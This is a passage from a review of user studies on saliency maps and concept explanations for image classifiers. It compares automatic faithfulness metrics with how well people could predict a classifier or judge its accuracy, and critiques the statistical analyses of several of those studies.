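Some of this disagreement is probably noise too. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected correlation is only about 0.4 even if the true orders are identical. The difference between Grad-CAM and the plain gradient is less likely to be noise. People predicted the husky classifier 17 points better with Grad-CAM than with the plain gradient, but did 2 points worse with it on the leaves. This 19-point change is about four times its standard error, although it comes from the pair with the largest contrast. The 2-point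 difference on the leaves could easily be chance, so the data show that Grad-CAM lost its advantage there, but not that the plain gradient was better.

Colin and colleagues think this depends on the size of the features each network used. The husky classifier relied on the background, and the plain gradient breaks such a large area into specks that look like many separate clues. The leaf classifier seemed to use veins or the leaf's edge, which Grad-CAM's grid and Occlusion's patches are too coarse to mark precisely. This explanation came after the results, but others could test it by varying the size of the relevant feature while keeping everything else the same.

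### Simpler maps

Deletion scores didn't account for the maps' failure on foxes. Perhaps the maps were too complicated to read. In theory, an image's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce it, but nobody can calculate this exactly in general. Colin and colleagues instead compressed the heatmaps as JPEGs and measured the file sizes, since simpler images generally compress to smaller files.

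On huskies and wolves, the simpler maps were clearly more useful, but the result on leaves was inconclusive. The fox maps weren't notably more complex than the others, so complexity doesn't explain why the fox maps failed.

In the husky result, the effect of a map's simplicity is hard to separate from the effect of feature size. A smooth Grad-CAM blob makes a small file, but it also suits a network that uses a large area of background. Researchers could test whether simplicity itself helps by blurring one method's maps by different amounts and checking whether people do better with the blurrier ones, including on a task where the important features are small.

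### Where the network looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues favor the explanation that a saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not which visual feature the network responds to there. If a map highlights an animal's ears, the network may be responding to whether they are pointed or rounded, or to how wide they are at the base. People can often work out the feature when the highlighted areas of two classes look different, as snow and grass do, but the ears of two fox species are much harder to compare.

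They tested this by cutting out the patches that each method marked as most important and measuring how similar the patches from the two classes looked. They used LPIPS, which compares images using the features of a trained network and approximates human judgements of similarity well. Subtracting the LPIPS value from 1 gives a similarity score.

The patches were most alike on the foxes, with similarity scores of 0.378 to 0.410, and least alike on huskies and wolves, with scores of 0.241 to 0.309. Colin and colleagues report a strong correlation between similarity and Utility, and suggest that maps may stop being useful above some threshold of similarity.

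Across all 18 points, Pearson's correlation calculated from their tables is about −0.75, but most of that comes from differences between the three tasks. The correlation weakens to about −0.46, just short of significance, when each task's average is subtracted from both measures. Within each task, Spearman's correlation is −0.99 on huskies and wolves, −0.26 on leaves and −0.38 on foxes. The pattern is clear only on huskies and wolves, which is also the only task that ranks the six methods reliably.

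The leaves also provide a counterexample to the threshold. Integrated Gradients had a similarity score of 0.411 there, slightly higher than any method on the foxes, yet it helped people significantly. Colin and colleagues say a threshold may exist, but if it does, their similarity measure doesn't show where it is.

Their similarity measure also depends on the maps, so the near-perfect correlation for huskies may have a different cause. A map that correctly marked the background would select patches of snow and grass, which look different, while one that wrongly marked the animals would select fur and faces, which look alike. Low similarity may therefore indicate that a map marked the right evidence, in which case the correlation would suggest that faithfulness does help. Computing similarity from the same fixed regions for every method would avoid this problem.

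### Telling people what the network sees

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *CRAFT* by giving people the missing information on the same three tasks. Several of them had worked on the original study.

CRAFT cuts photographs into crops and sorts a network's responses to them into recurring patterns, called concepts. It estimates how much each concept affects the prediction, shows crops that represent it, and adds a heatmap of where it appears in a new photograph. In one example, a network labels a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap only marks a region of the picture, while CRAFT identifies "dirt" and "ski pants" as the two most influential concepts, which suggests that the network learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow.

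| Explanation shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the six saliency methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE, an earlier concept method | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On images of huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's concepts and heatmaps correctly predicted the classifier's output about 94 percent of the time. Concepts alone helped only slightly more than Grad-CAM, so the heatmaps seem to have helped too. On images of leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best saliency methods was about 1 point of accuracy, which is too small to mean much.

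These comparisons have two limitations. Fel and colleagues reused Colin and colleagues' scores for the saliency methods and the condition without explanations, so participants weren't randomly assigned between those conditions and CRAFT. People who used CRAFT also saw crops from other photographs, so they may have learned more simply because they had more examples of what the classifier responds to.

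The fox task is the main problem for the account. Knowing where to look was supposed to be insufficient there, so information about what the network sees should have helped most. But CRAFT scored 0.87, lower than all six saliency methods. With ACE, people matched the classifier only 47 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent with no explanation. CRAFT's largest gain came on the husky and wolf task, where ordinary heatmaps already worked.

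CRAFT may have found the wrong concepts for the foxes, or concepts that people couldn't tell apart. The network's mistakes may also follow no rule simple enough to learn from 15 photographs. Half the fox photographs were ones the network got wrong, and people who saw no explanation did only moderately better than chance. If there was no simple rule, no explanation of this kind would have helped, and the failure would be only weak evidence about heatmaps in particular.

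*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) considers another possible cause, that networks reason too differently from humans for people to make sense of an explanation. Fel trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as to classify images, and they became more accurate. Higher accuracy doesn't show that people can predict such a network better, but a forward-prediction experiment comparing it with an ordinary network would test this.

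### A second test of concept explanations

A different team, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), later used the Utility measure in *VisionLogic* to test 465 people on huskies and wolves, otters and beavers, and the two fox species. Their method selects a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the network's prediction, then searches for the part of the photograph that supports each one. It accepts a region only if blurring it switches the feature off.

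VisionLogic had higher Utility than ACE and CRAFT on all three tasks, and the differences were significant on the first two. On the fox task, however, people did best with no explanation.

This is only a partial replication of the earlier fox result, because the task seems to have been much easier. People who trained without explanations matched the classifier on 84 to 89 percent of the new fox photographs, compared with 59 to 62 percent in Colin and colleagues' experiment. Their average was about 86 percent, so the highest possible Utility is about 1.17, which leaves little room for any explanation to help.

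The baseline affected the results for huskies too. ACE had a Utility of 1.15 in Fel and colleagues' study and 1.01 in this one, although people who used it were right about 71 and 69 percent of the time. Most of the difference comes from the groups without explanations, who averaged 62 percent in the first study and 68 percent in the second. Every method on a task shares the same baseline group, so an unusually weak group raises all their scores. That doesn't change the order within a task, but it can move six of the 18 points in Colin and colleagues' plots at once.

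Both concept studies provide a little evidence for perturbation tests. Fel and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion on concepts instead of pixels. CRAFT's method of ranking concepts by importance did better on both than ACE's, and people did better with CRAFT than with ACE on every task. VisionLogic builds a perturbation test into the explanation and had higher Utility than either. However, the three methods differ in which concepts they find and how they display them. To isolate the effect of the test, researchers would have to show people the same method's explanations with and without the regions that fail it.

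## Seven metrics compared with users' estimates of classifier accuracy

Kares and colleagues tested a wider range of metrics than any of the studies above. They used seven metrics to score the same maps for faithfulness, localization, robustness and complexity, and compared the scores with how well people judged a classifier's accuracy.

The researchers recruited 175 graduates in information or communication technology and excluded seven, leaving 168. Their results tables cover 166, but the two missing people are too few to matter. About half had no experience with saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME.

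Participants read instructions, passed a comprehension test and practised twice, then worked through 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they estimated a ResNet-50 network's accuracy from three maps and predicted its success on six more photographs.

### Small differences between the groups

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. Satisfaction averaged 3.98 out of 5 with Grad-CAM, 0.07 lower with Guided Backpropagation and 0.11 lower with LIME. The 95 percent confidence intervals make a drop of more than about a third of a point unlikely.

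People who saw Grad-CAM maps misjudged the classifier's accuracy by an average of 18.08 percentage points. The error was 2.20 points larger with Guided Backpropagation (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 4.24) and 3.23 points larger with LIME (1.33 to 5.13). The difference between Guided Backpropagation and LIME was not significant.

These gaps are small in practice. If the network gets 75 percent of a class right, people who underestimate its accuracy would typically guess about 57 percent with Grad-CAM and 55 percent with Guided Backpropagation. When predicting individual photographs, people were wrong 37 percent of the time with Grad-CAM, 39 percent with Guided Backpropagation and 40 percent with LIME. Over all 72 photographs, someone using Guided Backpropagation would make one or two more mistakes than someone using Grad-CAM, a difference that was not significant.

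Small gaps between methods seem to be common. *How explainable AI affects human performance* found that the effects of saliency maps depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on factors related to the explanations.

Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best, so they did not expect Grad-CAM's lead. But the display may have helped Grad-CAM. Its heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. All participants also saw the original photograph directly above the map, but matching the two was easier with Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference.

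The study had no group that worked without maps, so its only baseline is guessing. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates of 37 to 40 percent as slightly better than chance, but a 50 percent error rate is easy to beat on this task. A ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the photographs in the study were typical, someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right would have been wrong only about 25 percent of the time.

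### Which way the sparseness score runs

Four of the seven metrics are familiar: insertion, deletion, monotonicity and the energy pointing game. The fifth, average sensitivity, measures robustness by making small changes to the photograph, redrawing the map each time and averaging how much the map changes. A lower score is better, on the theory that people struggle to learn from explanations that differ between nearly identical photographs.

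The other two metrics measure complexity. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each pixel's share of the map's total absolute saliency. It is zero if one pixel has all the saliency. DEEL-AI notes in its explanation toolkit's documentation that entropy approaches ln n when the saliency is spread evenly over n pixels. Lower entropy means a more concentrated map.

Kares and colleagues also treat a low sparseness score as the sign of a concise map. But they computed it with Quantus, an open-source toolkit whose documentation defines sparseness as the Gini index of the absolute saliency values and lists higher scores as better. DEEL-AI's *Sparseness* gives the formula, for values x₁ to xₙ sorted from smallest to largest:

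Gini = 2 × Σ(i × xᵢ) / (n × Σxᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

The score is 0 for a map of four pixels with equal saliency, and 0.75 if one of the four has all the saliency. A higher score therefore means a sparser map, but Kares and colleagues read it the opposite way.

Their own averages support this correction. The table gives them with the direction of sparseness reversed and adds people's average error.

| Measure | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
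|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | Higher | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy pointing game | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Error in people's estimates (points) | Lower | 18.08 | 20.28 | 21.31 |

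Guided Backpropagation's maps are the most concentrated by entropy, and Grad-CAM's are the least. Sparseness gives the same order if a higher score means a sparser map, and the reverse order if a lower score does. On a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, a map would have an entropy of 10.49 if it spread its saliency evenly over about 36,000 of the 50,176 pixels. The equivalent for Guided Backpropagation is about 11,000 pixels.

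### The cost of choosing the metric winner

Kares and colleagues count Guided Backpropagation as best on four of the seven metrics. With sparseness corrected, it is best on five, so the mismatch with people's performance is slightly larger than they reported. Choosing a method by any of those five metrics would have added 2.20 points of error to people's estimates, compared with Grad-CAM. Choosing by average sensitivity would have meant using LIME, which would have added 3.23 points. Only insertion ranks Grad-CAM first, and with three methods to choose from, one metric in seven could easily do that by chance.

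Known biases in the perturbation scores may explain some of these results. Deletion tends to give better scores to speckled maps like Guided Backpropagation's, and insertion to smooth ones like Grad-CAM's.

For this reason, one of the study's practical suggestions is doubtful. Kares and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive but say that Guided Backpropagation may be more appropriate than Grad-CAM for regulatory audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most. An auditor who wants to know what a network has learned should give more weight to Guided Backpropagation's failure on the randomization test than to its good deletion score.

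### Associations within each method

Kares and colleagues also asked whether people using the same method made smaller errors when their maps scored better. They averaged each metric over the three maps shown for a class, then fitted a separate model for each metric and method. The table shows the estimated change in people's error, in percentage points, when the metric rises by one unit. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level. The second column shows the expected sign if the metric tracked how much the maps help.

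| Metric | Expected sign | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | − | −6.85 | 0.54 | 9.54* |
| Deletion | + | 2.36 | 43.43* | 24.32* |
| Monotonicity | − | −5.53 | 32.37* | −0.86 |
| Sparseness (corrected) | − | 13.97 | −46.33* | −13.33* |
| Entropy | + | −15.26* | 9.03* | −1.38 |
| Average sensitivity | + | −305.60* | −1.63 | −95.04* |
| Energy pointing game | − | −13.80* | −17.78* | −5.38 |

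The metrics use different units, so the values in different rows aren't comparable. An energy score 0.1 higher was associated with an error about 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation. A deletion score 0.02 lower was associated with an error about 0.9 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation.

The large figure of −305.60 for average sensitivity means that a rise of only 0.06 would reduce the predicted error for Grad-CAM to zero. The scores for the 12 classes must therefore have been very close together, and the result depends on differences of a few hundredths.

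Deletion and the energy pointing game each had two significant results in the expected direction and none in the opposite direction. Insertion and monotonicity each had one significant result in the opposite direction. Average sensitivity had two, in which people made better estimates from less stable maps.

Kares and colleagues conclude that most of the metrics were inversely related to people's understanding. That conclusion is partly due to the sparseness error. Five of the 12 significant results had the expected sign as published, and seven do once sparseness is corrected.

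The correction also removes a contradiction in the results for Guided Backpropagation. In the published interpretation, people did better when the maps were more concentrated by one complexity metric but less concentrated by the other. After the correction, more concentrated maps are associated with smaller errors, whichever metric is used. This fits a suggestion in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that people may find narrowly focused maps easier to understand.

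Grad-CAM doesn't fit this, however. Its users did better when its maps were more spread out, as measured by entropy. Grad-CAM also had the most spread-out maps of the three methods, and its users did best overall. This needn't contradict Colin and colleagues' result for simpler maps on huskies and wolves, because they measured simplicity by file size, and a broad, smooth blob makes a small file but has high entropy.

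### Twelve classes counted as hundreds of observations

The asterisks probably overstate the evidence, mainly because of how the models treat the classes. Kares and colleagues also ran 21 tests and report no correction for multiple testing, but this is a smaller problem because 12 results were significant and chance alone should produce about one.

The model for each method used about 660 estimates, from about 55 people who each judged 12 classes. It allowed for some people being more accurate than others, but not for some classes being harder to judge than others. If the network gets 95 percent of one class right and most people guess about 70 percent, most of their errors will be similar. The model still treats their answers as 55 separate pieces of evidence about the metric, although the metric has only one value for that class.

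For a metric with one value per class, the variance of the estimated association is too small by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people who judged each class, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation in errors that comes from differences between classes. With m = 55 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 6.4, so the true standard error is about 2.5 times the reported one. A test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time would then give one about 44 percent of the time. Even with ρ = 0.02, the rate would be about 17 percent.

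With a false-positive rate of 44 percent, about nine of the 21 tests would be significant even if no metric were related to people's errors. The actual ρ is unknown, but 0.1 is not an extreme assumption when the right answer differs between classes.

The same problem occurs in other fields. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues describe how, in studies of how accurately people judge their own memory, analysing the results only by participant can produce too many false positives when the items differ. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* reports simulations in which a related mistake, ignoring differences between clusters in the size of an effect, produced false-positive rates of about 20 to 50 percent.

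Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that conclusions from such analyses technically apply only to the exact stimuli in the study. They were writing about brain imaging, but the same limit applies to a study of 12 ImageNet classes. It also applies, less severely, to Grad-CAM's advantage in the comparison between groups. If all three groups judged the same classes, a class that was hard for everyone wouldn't favour any method, but Grad-CAM might happen to suit these 12 classes better than it suits other classes.

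The usual remedy is to model the classes, like the participants, as a sample from a larger set (*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, 2012). A simpler check would be to average people's errors for each class and correlate the 12 averages with the metric. The correlation would have to be above about 0.58 or below about -0.58 to be significant.

### Other explanations for the two successes

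Deletion and the energy pointing game had the expected sign for all three methods, though some of the results weren't significant. This is some evidence against the claim that no automatic metric is related to human performance. But if the three groups saw the same photographs, their results aren't independent, because any peculiarity of those photographs could affect all three.

Object size is one such peculiarity. A map that gave every pixel the same value would have an energy score equal to the share of the image inside the box, so large objects raise the score regardless of the saliency method. If people also judged classes with large, clear objects more accurately, the energy score would predict their errors even if the maps made no difference.

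The instructions may also have contributed, because they told participants that highlights on an animal's distinctive features suggest the classifier is working well and that highlights elsewhere suggest it is working poorly. A comprehension question then tested participants on this rule. Suppose the classifier gets 80 percent right in each of two classes, and a participant estimates 80 percent when the maps lie on the object and 50 percent when they don't. Her errors are 0 and 30 points, and the energy score predicts them perfectly, even though the classifier is equally accurate wherever the highlights fall.

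To rule this out, researchers could check whether people gave higher estimates for the classes that the network classified more accurately, and whether they did this better when the maps scored well. The absolute error can't show this because it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

The evidence for deletion has a different weakness, because the network's confidence may explain part of it. In the LIME group, higher deletion scores and higher insertion scores both went with larger errors, which counts as a success for deletion but a failure for insertion. Both scores tend to rise when the network is more confident. If people were cautious and rarely guessed above 70 percent, their errors would be largest on the classes that the network found easiest, which would produce both results. This can't fully explain the results, because the same pattern should then have appeared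 with Grad-CAM, where neither association was significant and the one for insertion had the opposite sign. Adding the network's original confidence to the statistical models would show how much of deletion's apparent success remains.

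## Experiments that vary the correctness of the explanation

Kares and colleagues' participants were slightly better at judging a classifier with Grad-CAM than with Guided Backpropagation. Either the maps' faithfulness or the way they were displayed could explain the difference. Every comparison of existing attribution methods has this problem, because switching methods changes the maps' faithfulness, sparsity, complexity and appearance together, and three or six methods provide too few data points to separate the effects statistically. Comparing images within one method avoids some of this problem, but an image whose map scores well may also be easier to judge for other reasons, such as the size of the object.

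To isolate the effect of correctness, researchers can start with maps they know to be right, make some of them wrong by a fixed amount without changing how they look, and randomly assign participants to the versions. If participants with the less correct maps do worse, the loss of correctness is the likely cause.

### A highlight that slides off its target

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 200 online participants. They used line graphs instead of photographs so that participants couldn't rely on recognising a familiar object. Each graph showed a curve of 200 points, made by adding one feature, 30 points wide, to a random wobble. The feature was a peak in Class A and a valley in Class B. The wobble had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't easily pick out the feature by eye.

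Participants thought they were predicting an AI's labels, but Baer and colleagues had assigned the labels themselves based on the feature. The researchers therefore knew exactly which part of each curve determined its label, which they wouldn't know for an ordinary trained network.

A heatmap highlighted part of each curve. For one group, it lay over the feature. For the other three, the researchers slid it left or right at random, so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the feature. At 70 percent, 21 of the 30 highlighted points lay on the feature and 9 on the wobble beside it. The heatmaps had the same colours, smoothing and level of noise in all four groups.

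The highlight's position was unrelated to the class, so participants had to work out that a peak in the highlighted stretch meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without it. They saw the heatmaps in both phases. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the feature | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the correct rule |
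|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons before collecting data. For each, they tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points (two extra errors in 20) or more.

| Groups compared | Change in accuracy (points) | 95 percent confidence interval | Result |
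|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Accuracy fell |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Accuracy fell |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Accuracy fell |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | No fall of 10 points or more |

The researchers didn't correct for running five tests, but all three significant results would still be significant after a correction. Less correct explanations made people worse at predicting the supposed AI, and the maps' appearance can't be the reason. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent correctness doesn't settle whether a small error matters, because the true loss could be anywhere from zero to 15 points.

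### A threshold or a floor

Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 percent correctness, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation for the flat result between 70 and 55 percent is that performance had little room to fall. At 70 percent, people were only 4.4 points better than guessing. A further fall of 10 points would have put them well below chance, which would happen only if the maps systematically misled them, so the study was almost certain to rule out a fall that large.

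The two steps above it are similar in size, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing fits the four averages about as well as a threshold does. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that four levels are too few to determine the shape of the curve, and suggest testing more levels between 70 and 100 percent. An easier task would help distinguish the lower levels, because accuracy could fall further before people were guessing.

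Whichever shape is right, more correct explanations don't necessarily improve understanding. Raising the overlap from 55 to 70 percent would be a large improvement on a leaderboard, but these participants understood about as little at 70 percent as at 55.

### Who learned the rule

The averages conceal large differences between participants. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near chance. If the other 28 averaged 50 percent, the 23 must have averaged about 92 percent to produce the overall average.

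At 70 and 55 percent overlap, nobody got more than 15 curves right. The standard deviations in those groups, 13.1 and 12.5 points, are only a little larger than the 11.2 that guessing would produce. So the less correct maps mainly reduced the number of people who figured out how to do the task at all, rather than lowering everyone's score by a few points.

It is unclear why so many people failed with correct maps. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across the four groups described only the heatmap, not the curve. One wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas". This resembles the explanation Colin and colleagues favour for their fox task, that a map can show people where to look without showing them what the classifier detects there.

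People who could predict the labels could not always state the rule. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct maps, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong one, such as the curve's overall trend, and 2 described none. The other 11 may have learned to associate shapes with labels without realizing it, or struggled to put an abstract pattern into words.

In the 85 percent group, 17 people described the rule correctly, slightly more than in the group with fully correct maps, but only 8 of them got at least 16 curves right. Perhaps they knew to look for a peak or a valley, but the displaced highlight sometimes led them to the wrong one. If so, a slightly wrong map interferes less with learning a rule than with applying it. Baer and colleagues kept the overlap constant for each participant, but researchers could test this explanation by training people on correct maps and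 testing them on displaced ones, and vice versa.

### From curves to photographs

This is better evidence that correctness matters than any correlation between existing methods could be, but it comes from one simple artificial task. The study used no photographs or trained network and did not compute a perturbation score.

Photographs could make people either more or less tolerant of errors in a saliency map, depending on what the classifier relies on. If it relies on snow, a highlight can be far from the correct place and still fall on snow. The leaf classifier in Colin and colleagues' study seemed to rely on veins and edges, which a highlight misplaced by the same distance could miss entirely. The same percentage of overlap is therefore unlikely to affect people equally across classifiers.

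The type of error matters as well as its size. If Baer and colleagues had always shifted the highlight nine points to the right, the overlap would still have been 70 percent, but participants could have learned from the feedback to look slightly to the left. Attribution methods often err consistently. For example, Grad-CAM's blobs spread beyond the relevant pixels, and people might learn to allow for that.

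The percentages also can't be converted into deletion or insertion scores. Baer and colleagues avoided perturbation scores because these scores depend on the settings used, which makes it hard to produce maps with an exact score. Guided Backpropagation's better deletion score in Kares and colleagues' study might reflect a large difference in correctness, or only that deletion tends to give speckled maps better scores.

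A version with photographs looks feasible. With a hand-built network like Zhang and colleagues', researchers would know the correct map and could displace it by set amounts. For a square region 100 pixels wide, moving the highlight 16 pixels across and 16 down leaves an overlap of about 70 percent. Researchers could then compute deletion and insertion scores for the same maps that participants see, and test whether the scores and people's performance both fall as the maps become less correct.

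### Deliberately wrong explanations

Other experiments have compared correct written explanations with deliberately wrong ones, and measured people's decisions instead of their ability to predict the AI. In these studies, an explanation is wrong if what it says about the bird, building or puzzle is false or irrelevant. A wrong explanation can still be faithful to the AI, because if the AI reasons badly, an accurate description of its reasoning will contain the same mistakes.

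Morrison and Spitzer summarise a study in which 136 people identified bird species with an AI whose explanations were sometimes wrong. According to Baer and colleagues, the wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially among non-experts.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from a language model that always named the right style. Of these three, one saw only the advice, one also saw a correct explanation, and one also saw an incorrect explanation that described features of a different style. All participants then classified more buildings without help.

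| Help received | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While they had the AI's help, people shown wrong explanations were 6.5 points less accurate than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021), a difference of about half a standard deviation. People shown wrong explanations did about as well as people who saw no explanation, so they mostly just missed the benefit of a correct one.

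Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own afterwards. This is possible, but their study doesn't establish it. In their planned test, the difference of 9.2 points was not significant after correction (p = 0.085), and its confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of wrong explanations to 20 points against them. They also point to a larger drop in accuracy when the AI's help ended. Compared with the group that had worked alone, the extra drop was 13.1 points after wrong explanations and 10.4 after correct ones, but each of those figures has a standard error of 5 points, so the gap between them is too small to mean much.

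In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot. The advice was right on 13 puzzles, but on 6 of those the explanation was misleading. In one, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

When the advice was right, students did significantly worse on the puzzles with misleading explanations. The standardised effect size was 0.51, meaning that one student's accuracy on the well-explained puzzles would be higher than another student's accuracy on the badly explained ones about 79 percent of the time. Each type of explanation had its own six or seven puzzles, so the puzzles themselves could account for some of the difference. Cabitza and colleagues report that the badly explained puzzles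 were easier, in which case the true effect may be larger.

Students were not significantly less confident on the badly explained puzzles, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students didn't notice anything wrong. But the errors suggest that some did notice. The advice was right, so every student who got one of these puzzles wrong had rejected the advice, and a strange explanation is an obvious reason to do so.

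Rejecting advice was always a mistake in the architecture study and in this part of the puzzle study, so neither can show whether a bad explanation would help people when the advice is also bad.

### Good explanations for wrong diagnoses

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, included wrong advice and used Grad-CAM maps on real medical images. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but mostly weren't radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, all shown with a finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia. The AI's suggestions were right 70 percent of the time. Participants saw no explanation for 20 X-rays, a saliency map for 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for 20.

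Three radiologists had used a seven-point scale to rate how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues note that this rating isn't a measure of faithfulness. They also didn't manipulate correctness, so X-rays with highly rated maps may have differed from the rest in other ways, though their statistical model allows for some X-rays being harder than others.

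Averaged over all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions, but highly rated explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, because they led people to accept the mistake. When a saliency map's rating didn't match the correctness of the AI's advice (a highly rated map for a wrong finding or a poorly rated map for a right one), people were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation.

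A faithful map could therefore help people because it looks wrong. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia because of a tube at the edge of the X-ray. A radiologist would give a poor rating to a map that marks the tube, but the map would give a doctor good reason to reject the diagnosis. A map that marked a cloudy patch of lung would look better but do more harm, because it would give the doctor a false reason to trust the diagnosis.

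This pattern could also hide a real relationship between a metric and team accuracy. Suppose higher-scoring maps raise team accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right and lower it by 5 when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the net gain is 2 points. If half its predictions are wrong, as in *HIVE*, the two effects cancel. This is another reason to analyse right and wrong predictions separately.

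### Satisfaction with poor explanations

People's ratings in these experiments were a poor guide to how much an explanation had helped them. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59 percent of participants with fully correct maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share was 40 percent among participants whose maps had 70 percent overlap and 37 percent among those whose maps had 55 percent overlap, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI's labels.

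With fully correct maps, ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct, but noise accounts for some of the difference between groups. When nearly everyone is guessing, the differences between their scores are mostly luck. The means and standard deviations imply that the accuracy scores had a reliability of about 0.85 with fully correct maps and only 0.2 to 0.3 in the two lowest groups. At 85 percent overlap, reliability was still about 0.67, so noise is a weaker explanation there. But a correlation based on 51 people has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way.

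Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, set out to show that almost any explanation, even an uninformative one, makes users more satisfied. They taught online workers two chess tactics using puzzles in which an assistant recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which means that the pawn attacks both pieces.

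The abstract presents the claim as demonstrated, but the results don't support it. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups, and people with no explanations were about as satisfied as the rest. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

On the test puzzles, people who had practised with useful explanations averaged 0.129, on a score that rewards speed and few moves, compared with 0.102 for people who had seen empty ones (p = 0.024). The first group didn't do significantly better than people with no explanations, who averaged 0.110. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 44 percent of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of errors, so the result is tentative. Still, a researcher who relied only on the satisfaction survey would have found no difference between the useful and empty explanations.

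The clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' study preferred written explanations to saliency maps, even though they were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations when the AI's advice was wrong. Seventy-eight percent ranked the AI with written explanations first or second out of four, and the AI with saliency maps had the worst average rank. Participants also thought that the AI with saliency maps was on average 17 percent less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both gave equally accurate advice.

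## What benchmark rankings of attribution methods can support

A developer choosing an attribution method will find many tables of automatic scores but few user studies. Researchers disagree about how much developers can conclude from the scores alone.

### Three views of the right test

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on users' opinions or performance. Users can't tell whether an explanation is right unless they already know how the model reached its decisions, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation. Their performance isn't a test of faithfulness either, because an unfaithful explanation can also improve it.

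But they also list forward prediction as a way to measure fidelity when an explanation can't make predictions of its own. If people can predict a model's output on new images after studying its saliency maps, and couldn't before, they probably learned something true about the model from the maps. Failure is less informative, because people may not understand a faithful map.

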